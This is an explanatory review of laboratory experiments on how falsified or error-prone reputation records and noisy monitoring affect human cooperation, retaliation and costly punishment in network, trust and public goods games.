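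About 60% of the players who could buy points bought less than half a point per round on average. The researchers call them "reliables" and the rest "cheaters". Cheaters cooperated less and mostly bought points when their true count had fallen to zero or one. They usually aimed to show a count of about three, which was enough to keep most neighbours from cutting them off.

Even after paying for their points, cheaters earned more than reliables. They earned about as much as the average player in the groups with honest records, so the reliables bore the losses. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), rose from 0.271 to 0.370.

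A player who always defects and pays 12 points a round to show a count of three earns 10 points a round from each cooperating neighbour. A player who reaches the same count by cooperating in three rounds out of five earns 8.2 on average. Faking is therefore more profitable for anyone with at least seven cooperating neighbours. Players started with only four neighbours, but almost everyone was eventually linked, and about half the group was cooperating. In a pilot session, raising the count by one cost 9 points, and very few players paid for it. At that price, faking a count of three would have been more profitable only with at least 15 cooperating neighbours out of a possible 19.

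Antonioni and colleagues measured cooperation, but not how strongly a player's choice to defect depended on the neighbours' counts, so their results can't show whether retaliation weakened. Players cut links about 20% of the time in both versions, but accepted fewer new links when records could be false. In Singapore, by contrast, random errors made players more willing to offer links to people with poor records.

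Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, used a simulation to test whether the Lausanne results would hold in larger groups. In their model, a reliable agent's probability of cooperating is 0.95 times its neighbours' average displayed count divided by five. Half the agents are cheaters, who defect 30% of the time and otherwise follow the same rule. Cheaters buy points whenever their count falls below their neighbours' average, and reliable agents do so a quarter of the time. The researchers chose these values to match the experiment. Groups of 500 and 1,000 agents, playing for 100 rounds, showed the same trends as groups of 20, with smaller fluctuations.

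This suggests that a group of 20 is large enough to reveal the pattern if people behave the same way in larger groups. But the simulation can't test whether they do, because the share of cheaters is fixed in advance and payoffs don't affect anyone's choices. In a network where people have hundreds of links, the 4 points needed to improve a record would be tiny compared with the gain from defecting, so more people would probably cheat. The model also assumes that retaliation stays the same when records can be false, since its agents respond to displayed counts just as strongly as when records are honest. Lozano and colleagues stress that the model applies only to the setting of their experiment.

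### When cooperation collapsed

*The Fragility of Reputation under Manipulated Information* reports a much worse outcome. When players could pay to change what others saw of their past behaviour, many did, and cooperation collapsed from its high level under accurate records. A conference abstract of the study, Horvath, Qiu and Kovarik's *The Fragility of Reputation while Sustaining Cooperation under Manipulated Information*, adds that players could falsify only their last action and that almost all who did so were defectors.

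Another treatment let players pay to check whether others' records were true. Cooperation still fell to near zero, because players checked rarely and often checked the wrong people. Nobody has a reason to pay to make their own record look worse, so only good records are worth checking. Players may also check too little because the checker pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits if liars fear getting caught.

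Several differences in design could explain why cooperation survived in Lausanne but not in the later experiment. One is which part of the record players could falsify. Cuesta and colleagues had found that people give a lot of weight to someone's most recent action. Players in the later experiment could falsify only that action, while the Lausanne display never showed it separately.

Cooperation in Lausanne also had less room to fall. Antonioni and colleagues suggest that it was lower than in similar experiments, even with honest records, because a bare count left players uncertain about one another. People who already rely little on records are less affected when those records become unreliable. Deception was also fairly harmless, since a cooperator who linked with a disguised defector earned 0, the same as with no link.

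Finally, a steady defector in Lausanne had to buy three points every round to look moderately cooperative, while a defector in the later experiment had to change only one action. How much easier this made cheating depends on the price. The Lausanne game may also have been too short for cooperation to break down, and Antonioni and colleagues do not rule out a later decline. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

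The two abstracts describe cooperation, falsification and checking, but not how strongly players responded to each other's records. Cooperation could have collapsed because people stopped believing good records, or because defectors with false records kept their partners and other players copied the defectors.

### When people can misstate what they gave

*Misrepresentation of group contributions undermines conditional cooperation* (van den Berg, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the response to falsified records directly, in an online experiment with 870 people in China and the United States. Participants played in groups of five that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 5 points and chose how many to put into a group project. The computer multiplied the total by a random number between 1.5 and 2.5 and shared the result equally. In half the treatments, players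 entered both a true contribution and a stated one. The others saw only the stated one, and lying cost no points.

Across both countries, 77% of people lied about their contribution at least once, and 19% did so in every round. Most overstated what they had given, though about one in nine tended to understate it.

When reported contributions were accurate, players gave 0.60 points more for each extra point the others had given on average in the previous round. This increase was only 0.27 points when players could misstate their contributions, and the difference was significant in both countries.

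In the United States, average contributions were about the same in all treatments, even though the response had weakened. In China, the possibility of lying lowered contributions only when players saw each member's stated contribution, not when they saw just the group total.

Players could not see who had lied, but they could sometimes tell that someone had, because everyone saw the size of the project after the multiplication. If all five members said they had given everything, the project should have held between 37.5 and 62.5 points. If it held only 20, somebody had lied. In general, the stated contributions could not match the project's size if their total was more than about 1.67 times the true one. Detecting lies this way may be why players gave less after rounds in which the others had lied more. The 0.27 measures their response to what others said, and they may have responded more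 strongly to what they inferred from the project's size.

### Accidents that make honest people look bad

Random errors had a different effect in a trust game. In *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement* (Hajikhameneh and Rubin, 2017), 576 people played as investors or agents. An investor could opt out, in which case both earned 10 points, or trust the agent with the money. The agent could then split 40 points equally or keep them all. If the agent split them, the investor could still lose their share by chance, with a probability of 0%, 5%, 10% or 30% depending on the treatment. An investor who received nothing couldn't tell whether the agent had cheated.

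The same two people never met twice, so investors couldn't retaliate directly. They could report an agent who had returned nothing, either for free or for 5 points. This gave the agent a permanent bad reputation that every later investor would see. The punishment was collective, since it worked only if other investors refused to deal with that agent. The table shows how often investors trusted agents with each kind of reputation:

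| Chance of accidental loss | None | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting free** | | | | |
| Trusted agents with a good reputation | 95% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| Trusted agents with a bad reputation | 25% | 42% | 29% | 26% |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| **Reporting costs 5 points** | | | | |
| Trusted agents with a good reputation | 83% | 88% | 62% | 67% |
| Trusted agents with a bad reputation | 17% | 33% | 28% | 15% |
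| Difference | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

An agent's reputation mattered less to investors in every treatment with accidents than in the matching treatment without them. A 5% risk of accidents made investors much more willing to trust agents with bad reputations. This increase was clearly significant when reporting cost 5 points, but only at the 10% level when reporting was free.

This leniency lost the investors money on average. With a 5% risk, trusting an agent is worthwhile only if the agent splits the money at least 53% of the time. Agents with bad reputations split it 38% of the time when reporting was free and 19% when it cost 5 points. But trusting them also created extra money, most of which the agents kept. When reporting cost 5 points, average earnings across both roles were about the same with a 5% risk as with none (16.5 and 16.3 points a round). When reporting was free, average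 earnings fell from 17.8 with no risk to 16.3 with a 5% risk.

Investors also reported fewer losses when accidents were possible. When reporting was free, they reported every loss caused by an agent with a good reputation if there was no risk of accidents, and 78% if the risk was 30%. About half of those losses at the 30% risk level were accidents, so many agents lost their good reputations without having cheated. When reporting cost 5 points, investors reported 50% of such losses with no risk of accidents and 31% with a 30% risk.

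Accidents in this game could make an honest agent look like a cheat, so a bad reputation was weaker evidence of cheating than it seemed. Accidents could never make a cheat look honest, but a good reputation still didn't prove honesty, because some investors who were cheated didn't file a report.

### Which records become suspect

Fonseca and Peters (2017) argue that people should rely less on gossip when it may be inaccurate, whether through error or deliberate distortion. The two problems affect different records, however. Suppose Ann sees one of Ben's past actions and wants to know whether he really cooperated. In one case, the computer reverses 15% of the actions on display. In the other, 60% of those who defected pay to show cooperation, and everyone else leaves their record alone. The 60% is an assumption, and the other figures follow from Bayes' rule:

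| Share of people who really cooperated | Chance errors: Ben appears to have cooperated | Chance errors: Ben appears to have defected | Falsification: Ben appears to have cooperated | Falsification: Ben appears to have defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 41% | 87% | 0% |
| 50% | 85% | 15% | 63% | 0% |
| 20% | 59% | 4% | 29% | 0% |

Each percentage is the chance that Ben really cooperated. If errors happen by chance and the group is cooperative, Ann has a good reason not to retaliate against an apparent defection. Falsified records don't justify this leniency, because nobody falsifies a record to look like a defector. Ann should instead doubt people who appear to have cooperated, and retaliate against apparent defectors as strongly as before.

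Falsification also does more damage as cooperation declines. When 80% of people cooperate, there are few defectors to fake a record, and seeing cooperation instead of defection raises Ann's estimate by 87 percentage points. When only 20% cooperate, it raises her estimate by 29 points. With chance errors, the increase is 54 points at both levels of cooperation. As good records become less valuable, people have less reason to earn them honestly, which could lower cooperation further. This might explain why cooperation collapsed in the later network experiment but held at about half in Lausanne, though nobody has tested it.

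Ann also knows less about falsification than about chance errors. Singapore players knew the error rate, and it was the same for everyone. The number of people who falsify their records depends on the price and on what they gain, so Ann has to guess it. Two people could see the same record and reasonably reach different conclusions.

There is direct evidence that falsification makes people doubt good records. In three studies with 643 people in total, Chen, Wu and colleagues showed some participants signs that people had dishonestly improved their reputations (*How Do Dishonest Reputation Upgrading Cues Affect Reputation-Based Cooperation*). These participants cooperated less with partners who had good reputations, because they trusted them less.

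Yanyan Chen's master's thesis, *The Effect of Reputation Manipulation on Trust and Cooperation* (2023), found that in hypothetical games with 244 participants, the possibility of falsification lowered trust in people with good reputations and raised trust in people with bad ones. The table above doesn't predict the second effect. One possible explanation is that a person who could have bought a better record, but didn't, seems honest. That impression was partly right in Lausanne, where the players who rarely bought points also cooperated more.

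In a group game with 208 participants, also from the thesis, trust and cooperation fell when players could improve their own reputations, but did not change significantly when they could damage other people's. Lies about others were also fairly harmless in a gossip experiment, *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*. Some participants gossiped dishonestly about their rivals, yet people who had cooperated more in earlier rounds were still more likely to receive cooperation.

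A longer record helps Ann recognise chance errors, but it helps much less against falsification, because a cheater can pay to falsify it again every round. The price limits cheating. In Lausanne, a steady defector had to pay 20 points a round to show five cooperations out of five, and few cheaters tried to look that good. Most disguised defectors there had average records, so a perfect record was still fairly good evidence of cooperation.

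## Does paying to punish individuals still work when contributions are seen with error?

Players in the Singapore networks could not defect on one neighbour without hurting all the others. In some group experiments, members can pay to fine one person without hurting bystanders. But when contributions are seen with error, some fines always fall on people who did their share, and in some experiments people also fine apparent cheats less. Fines of ordinary size then often cost the group more than it gains from them.

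### The game

These experiments use a public goods game. Ambrus and Greiner (2012) ran one version with 339 students in Sydney for *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*. Each member of a group of three receives 20 tokens a round and either keeps them or puts them all into a common fund. Each contribution gives every member 10 points, including the contributor. Members earn 30 points each if all three contribute and 20 each if nobody does. But a player always earns 10 points more by keeping the tokens than by contributing them, so the game is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. A player who keeps the tokens is a free rider.

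After seeing the choices, each player can spend up to 5 points on fining each of the others. Each point spent takes 3 points from the target with a standard fine and 6 with a severe one.

In the treatments with errors, each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing as no contribution, while free riding was always shown correctly. Everyone saw the same record. The errors didn't affect points, and players learned their earnings only at the end, so the stakes were the same with and without errors.

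### Standard and severe fines

Groups stayed together for 50 rounds. The table shows earnings per player and round, with the gain from extra contributions measured against groups that had the same kind of record but no fines:

| | Share contributing | Gain from extra contributions | Cost of fines | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact records, no fines | 28% | – | – | 22.8 |
| Exact records, standard fines | 62% | 3.4 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
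| Exact records, severe fines | 88% | 6.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| Errors, no fines | 20% | – | – | 22.0 |
| Errors, standard fines | 48% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 19.1 |
| Errors, severe fines | 80% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 23.5 |

When records of contributions were exact, groups earned more under harsher fines. When records contained errors, the relation was U-shaped. Groups earned less with standard fines than with no fines, and about the same with severe fines as with none. The evidence is stronger for the gain from standard to severe fines (p = 0.033) than for the loss from no fines to standard ones, which is significant at the 5% level in a regression but not in a test that compares group averages (p = 0.319).

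When contributions were seen with error, players spent more than twice as much on standard fines, 1.45 points per player per round instead of 0.64. Apparent free riders received 2.2 points of fines instead of 1.3, and apparent contributors 0.4 instead of 0.2, though only the increase for apparent contributors is significant. With severe fines, apparent free riders received about 1.7 points with or without error.

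When records contained errors, fines were more likely to fall on people who had contributed, especially in the most cooperative groups. When most people contribute, an apparent free rider is more likely to be a contributor with a wrong record, just as a defection by someone who usually cooperates is probably an accident. By Bayes' rule, about 8% of apparent free riders had actually contributed when fines were standard and 48% of players contributed, compared with 29% when fines were severe and 80% contributed. Groups with exact records that contributed fully throughout never fined anyone. With errors, even successful groups kept seeing apparent free riders and paying to fine them.

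Each point of a standard fine made free riders about 4 percentage points more likely to contribute in the next round, and contributors about 10 percentage points less likely. The drop was only about 2 percentage points for contributors who knew that their record had been wrong. In Ambrus and Greiner's regressions, noise did not significantly change how free riders or contributors responded to fines, although they suggest in their introduction that it reduces the good effect of fining free riders.

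### Fewer fines or badly aimed ones?

*Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017) reports an experiment in Hangzhou that can separate weaker punishment from misdirected punishment. Participants were in groups of five, where free riding earned 12 points more than contributing. Under informal sanctions, members could fine one another, and each point spent took 4 from the target. Under formal sanctions, the computer fined every reported free rider 16 points, and each member paid 3 points a round to maintain the system. In the treatments with errors, each report had a 10% chance of being wrong, whether the member had contributed or not.

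Errors lowered earnings by about 12% under formal sanctions and 20% under informal ones. With informal sanctions and exact reports, members spent an average of 3.0 points a round fining each free rider and 0.2 fining each contributor. A free rider therefore lost 11.2 points more to fines than a contributor did, which nearly cancelled the 12 points gained by free riding. With errors, members spent 2.1 and 0.4 points, and the difference in losses fell to 6.8 points.

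If members had reacted to reports exactly as before, errors would have multiplied the 11.2 points by 1 − 2ε = 0.8, leaving 9.0. That drop comes from misdirected fines. The further drop to 6.8 is about as large and comes from smaller fines for people reported as free riders.

The second drop is partly because contributors do most of the fining and there were fewer of them. Individual contributors also became milder. They spent 1.07 points more on a reported free rider than on a reported contributor when reports were exact, and 0.70 more when reports could be wrong, a drop of about a third. The inference formula from the Singapore analysis predicts a drop of about a fifth when 60% of people contribute, which is roughly the rate in these groups. The estimate is too imprecise to tell whether people were more lenient than the formula predicts.

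Markussen and colleagues attribute the restraint to "scruples", a reluctance to risk hurting someone who had contributed. In their model, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, errors mean that punishment must be harsher to deter free riding, so scruples weaken punishment when it needs to be stronger. Scruples don't affect the computer's fine of 16 points, which even with errors leaves a free rider an average of 12.8 points worse off than a contributor, slightly more than the 12 points gained by free riding.

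After trying both formal and informal sanctions, groups voted on which to use. About half chose formal sanctions when reports were exact, about 70% when both systems had errors, and over 90% when only the informal one did. Across all the votes, the rise from half to 70% could be due to chance, but the preference for formal sanctions when only informal ones had errors remained after the researchers accounted for past earnings. Some people may simply dislike fining a person on doubtful evidence.

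In Bonn, people fined more often but more mildly. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, had 192 people play in groups of four for ten rounds. Players saw each contribution correctly all the time, 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and otherwise saw a random amount. They responded to being fined in about the same way at every level of accuracy. Earnings with 90% accuracy were similar to those in games without fines. With 50% accuracy they were lower, though players could have avoided the loss by not fining each other.

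### Letting the group decide

If one person's judgment is unreliable, a vote might do better. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) compared three punishment rules among 480 students in groups of five, with the same kind of error as before. Contributing cost a player 35 points and gave 15 to each of the other four. Under the individual rule, a member could pay 5 points to take 15 from another member. Under the voting rule, if at least three of the other four members voted to fine someone, that person lost 60 points and each of the four paid 5. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen member decided for everyone.

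| | Share contributing, exact records | Share contributing, errors | Net earnings, exact records | Net earnings, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fines | 47% | 38% | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Voting | 74% | 55% | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| One member decides | 55% | 42% | 49.6 | 45.9 |

Groups that voted on fines earned the most with or without errors, but their earnings fell the most when errors were introduced, and only their losses were statistically significant. There was no treatment without fines, so the experiment can't show whether the other two rules were better than having no fines. With errors, members were more willing to vote to fine an apparent free rider than to pay for a fine themselves. This may be partly because a decisive vote costs the voter 5 points and takes 60 from the target, while spending 5 points under the individual rule takes only 15.

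Voting made fines better targeted by blocking those that most members did not support. When records contained errors, people who appeared to have contributed lost 2.1 points a round under the individual rule and 0.2 under voting. But voting couldn't correct the errors, because all the voters saw the same wrong record. The reported averages imply that contributors with a wrong record lost about 15 points under the individual rule and 18 under voting, whereas real free riders lost 7 or 8. This is probably because most contributors are in cooperative groups, which fine apparent free riders heavily, while most free riders are in groups where few people fine others.

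Being fined made contributors less likely to contribute in the next round under the individual rule, but not under voting or when one member decided.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues got the opposite result from group decisions in the Utrecht experiment, where each member separately had a 20% chance of misreading another's choice. Under one rule, any member could pay 2 points to take 6 from another. Under the other two, fines took effect only if at least two or at least three members targeted the same person.

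| Change compared with rounds without fines | Cooperation, exact records | Cooperation, errors | Earnings, exact records | Earnings, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fines | +42 points | +30 points | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| Two must agree | +71 points | −3 points | +12.6 | −2.6 |
| Three must agree | +77 points | +4 points | +16.9 | −1.3 |

Requiring agreement protects contributors well. Suppose three members fine everyone they see defect. If each acts alone, a contributor has a 49% chance of receiving at least one fine by mistake. If all three must agree, the chance is under 1%, but a real defector escapes whenever any of the three sees cooperation, which happens 49% of the time. Errors also weaken individual fines. Without errors, the three members' fines would take 18 more points from a defector than from a contributor, which exceeds the 12 points gained by defecting. With errors, the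 difference is only 10.8 points, so a defector still comes out ahead.

Under both agreement rules, the chance that a player tried to fine an apparent defector was about 70 percentage points lower with errors than without. Under the individual rule, it was about the same with or without errors. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had expected people to fine more freely under the agreement rules, which prevent mistakes. Players weren't told about failed attempts, so perhaps they saw few fines take effect and stopped proposing them. Each combination of rule and error rate was tested in only two sessions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

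The contrast with Sydney probably depends on whether members share a record. A shared record makes it easy for voters to agree, even when it is wrong. With private impressions, members rarely make the same mistake, but they also rarely reach the same correct judgment. The Utrecht groups also changed every round and had twice the error rate, and defectors could be mistaken for cooperators, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

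### When the fine itself is random

Salahshour and colleagues randomised the size of fines but kept the contribution records exact. In the control group, each unit a player spent on a fine took 3 units from the target. In the noisiest treatment, it took a random amount between 0 and 6, averaging 3.

Average payoffs fell by 45%, from 10.1 units a round to 5.6. The chance that a player fined at least one person rose from 35% to 53%, and spending on fines rose from 1.95 to 2.8 units. Players also spent more on antisocial punishment, meaning fines for people who had contributed more than the punisher (0.93 units, up from 0.42), and fined the worst free riders less often. The share of players who contributed at least 8 of their 10 units fell from 62% to 31%.

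Mistaken records can't explain any of these results. People fined others more after being fined, which suggests revenge, and a fine of unpredictable size may be more likely to feel unfair. The experiment was not designed to test these motives. Sousa (2010) varied whether fines took effect and found that they could not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely.

The kind of error also matters in theory. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) compares several kinds in a model where people judge one another by how they treat third parties. Costly punishment helps when reputations fade or observers misperceive an action. It lowers payoffs when people make large errors in carrying out or judging actions, because cooperation falls and people have to punish too often. The Singapore errors were in carrying out actions, so this model suggests that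 adding fines to those networks could lower payoffs. In the experiments in this section, the errors were in records or fines instead.

### Better information, or rewards

People will sometimes pay to avoid punishing others on unreliable information. In *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas*, most participants paid a modest price for accurate information about others, and almost nobody bought a cheaper partial improvement. Those with imperfect information punished little, while those who had paid for accuracy fined uncooperative members, and earnings after costs rose substantially. In the network experiment with falsified records, by contrast, players rarely checked one another.

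A group can also punish everyone when it can't identify the culprit. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, collective punishment encouraged cooperation when members had helped to set up the system.

Rewards avoid some of the losses that mistakes cause. *Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Pan, Li and colleagues, compared rewards from a central authority, rewards from peers and no rewards. Central rewards generally produced the most cooperation, but peer rewards were the most efficient in every condition. A likely advantage over fines is that a reward sent to the wrong person still benefits someone. Misdirected rewards and fines both weaken incentives, but only the fine reduces the group's total earnings, as long as the reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver.

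### Fines compared with retaliation

We can compare these results with retaliation in networks by asking how much more people spent on fining apparent free riders than apparent contributors. The table divides this difference with errors by the difference without them, so a value below 1 means a weaker reaction to the record:

| | Reaction with errors, relative to without | Share contributing |
|---|---|---|
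| Groups of three, standard fines | 1.62 | 62% → 48% |
| Groups of three, severe fines | 1.03 | 88% → 80% |
| Groups of five in Sydney, individual fines | 0.86 | 47% → 38% |
| Groups of five in Sydney, voting | 0.92 | 74% → 55% |
| Groups of five in Hangzhou, fines by contributors | 0.65 | about 85% → 60% |

Only the Hangzhou figure is close to the drop of a third to almost a half in the Singapore networks. Errors therefore misdirect fines wherever they affect the record, but weaken them only in some experiments. Even where people punished as readily as before, fewer contributed.

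The difference may be partly because defection is profitable, while fining an apparent contributor only costs the punisher money. In Singapore, errors seem to have flattened the reaction partly by making people defect more on apparent cooperators. Apparent contributors did receive more standard fines when there were errors, but the increase was larger for apparent free riders.

The Utrecht experiment measured both kinds of punishment in the same people. Errors halved their response to seeing others cooperate, but under the individual rule errors did not change their willingness to fine someone they had seen defect. These results are not exactly comparable, because the first pools all three rules. In the Sydney groups of three, too, players kept withholding contributions from members who had not contributed, even though they could use the more targeted punishment of fining them.
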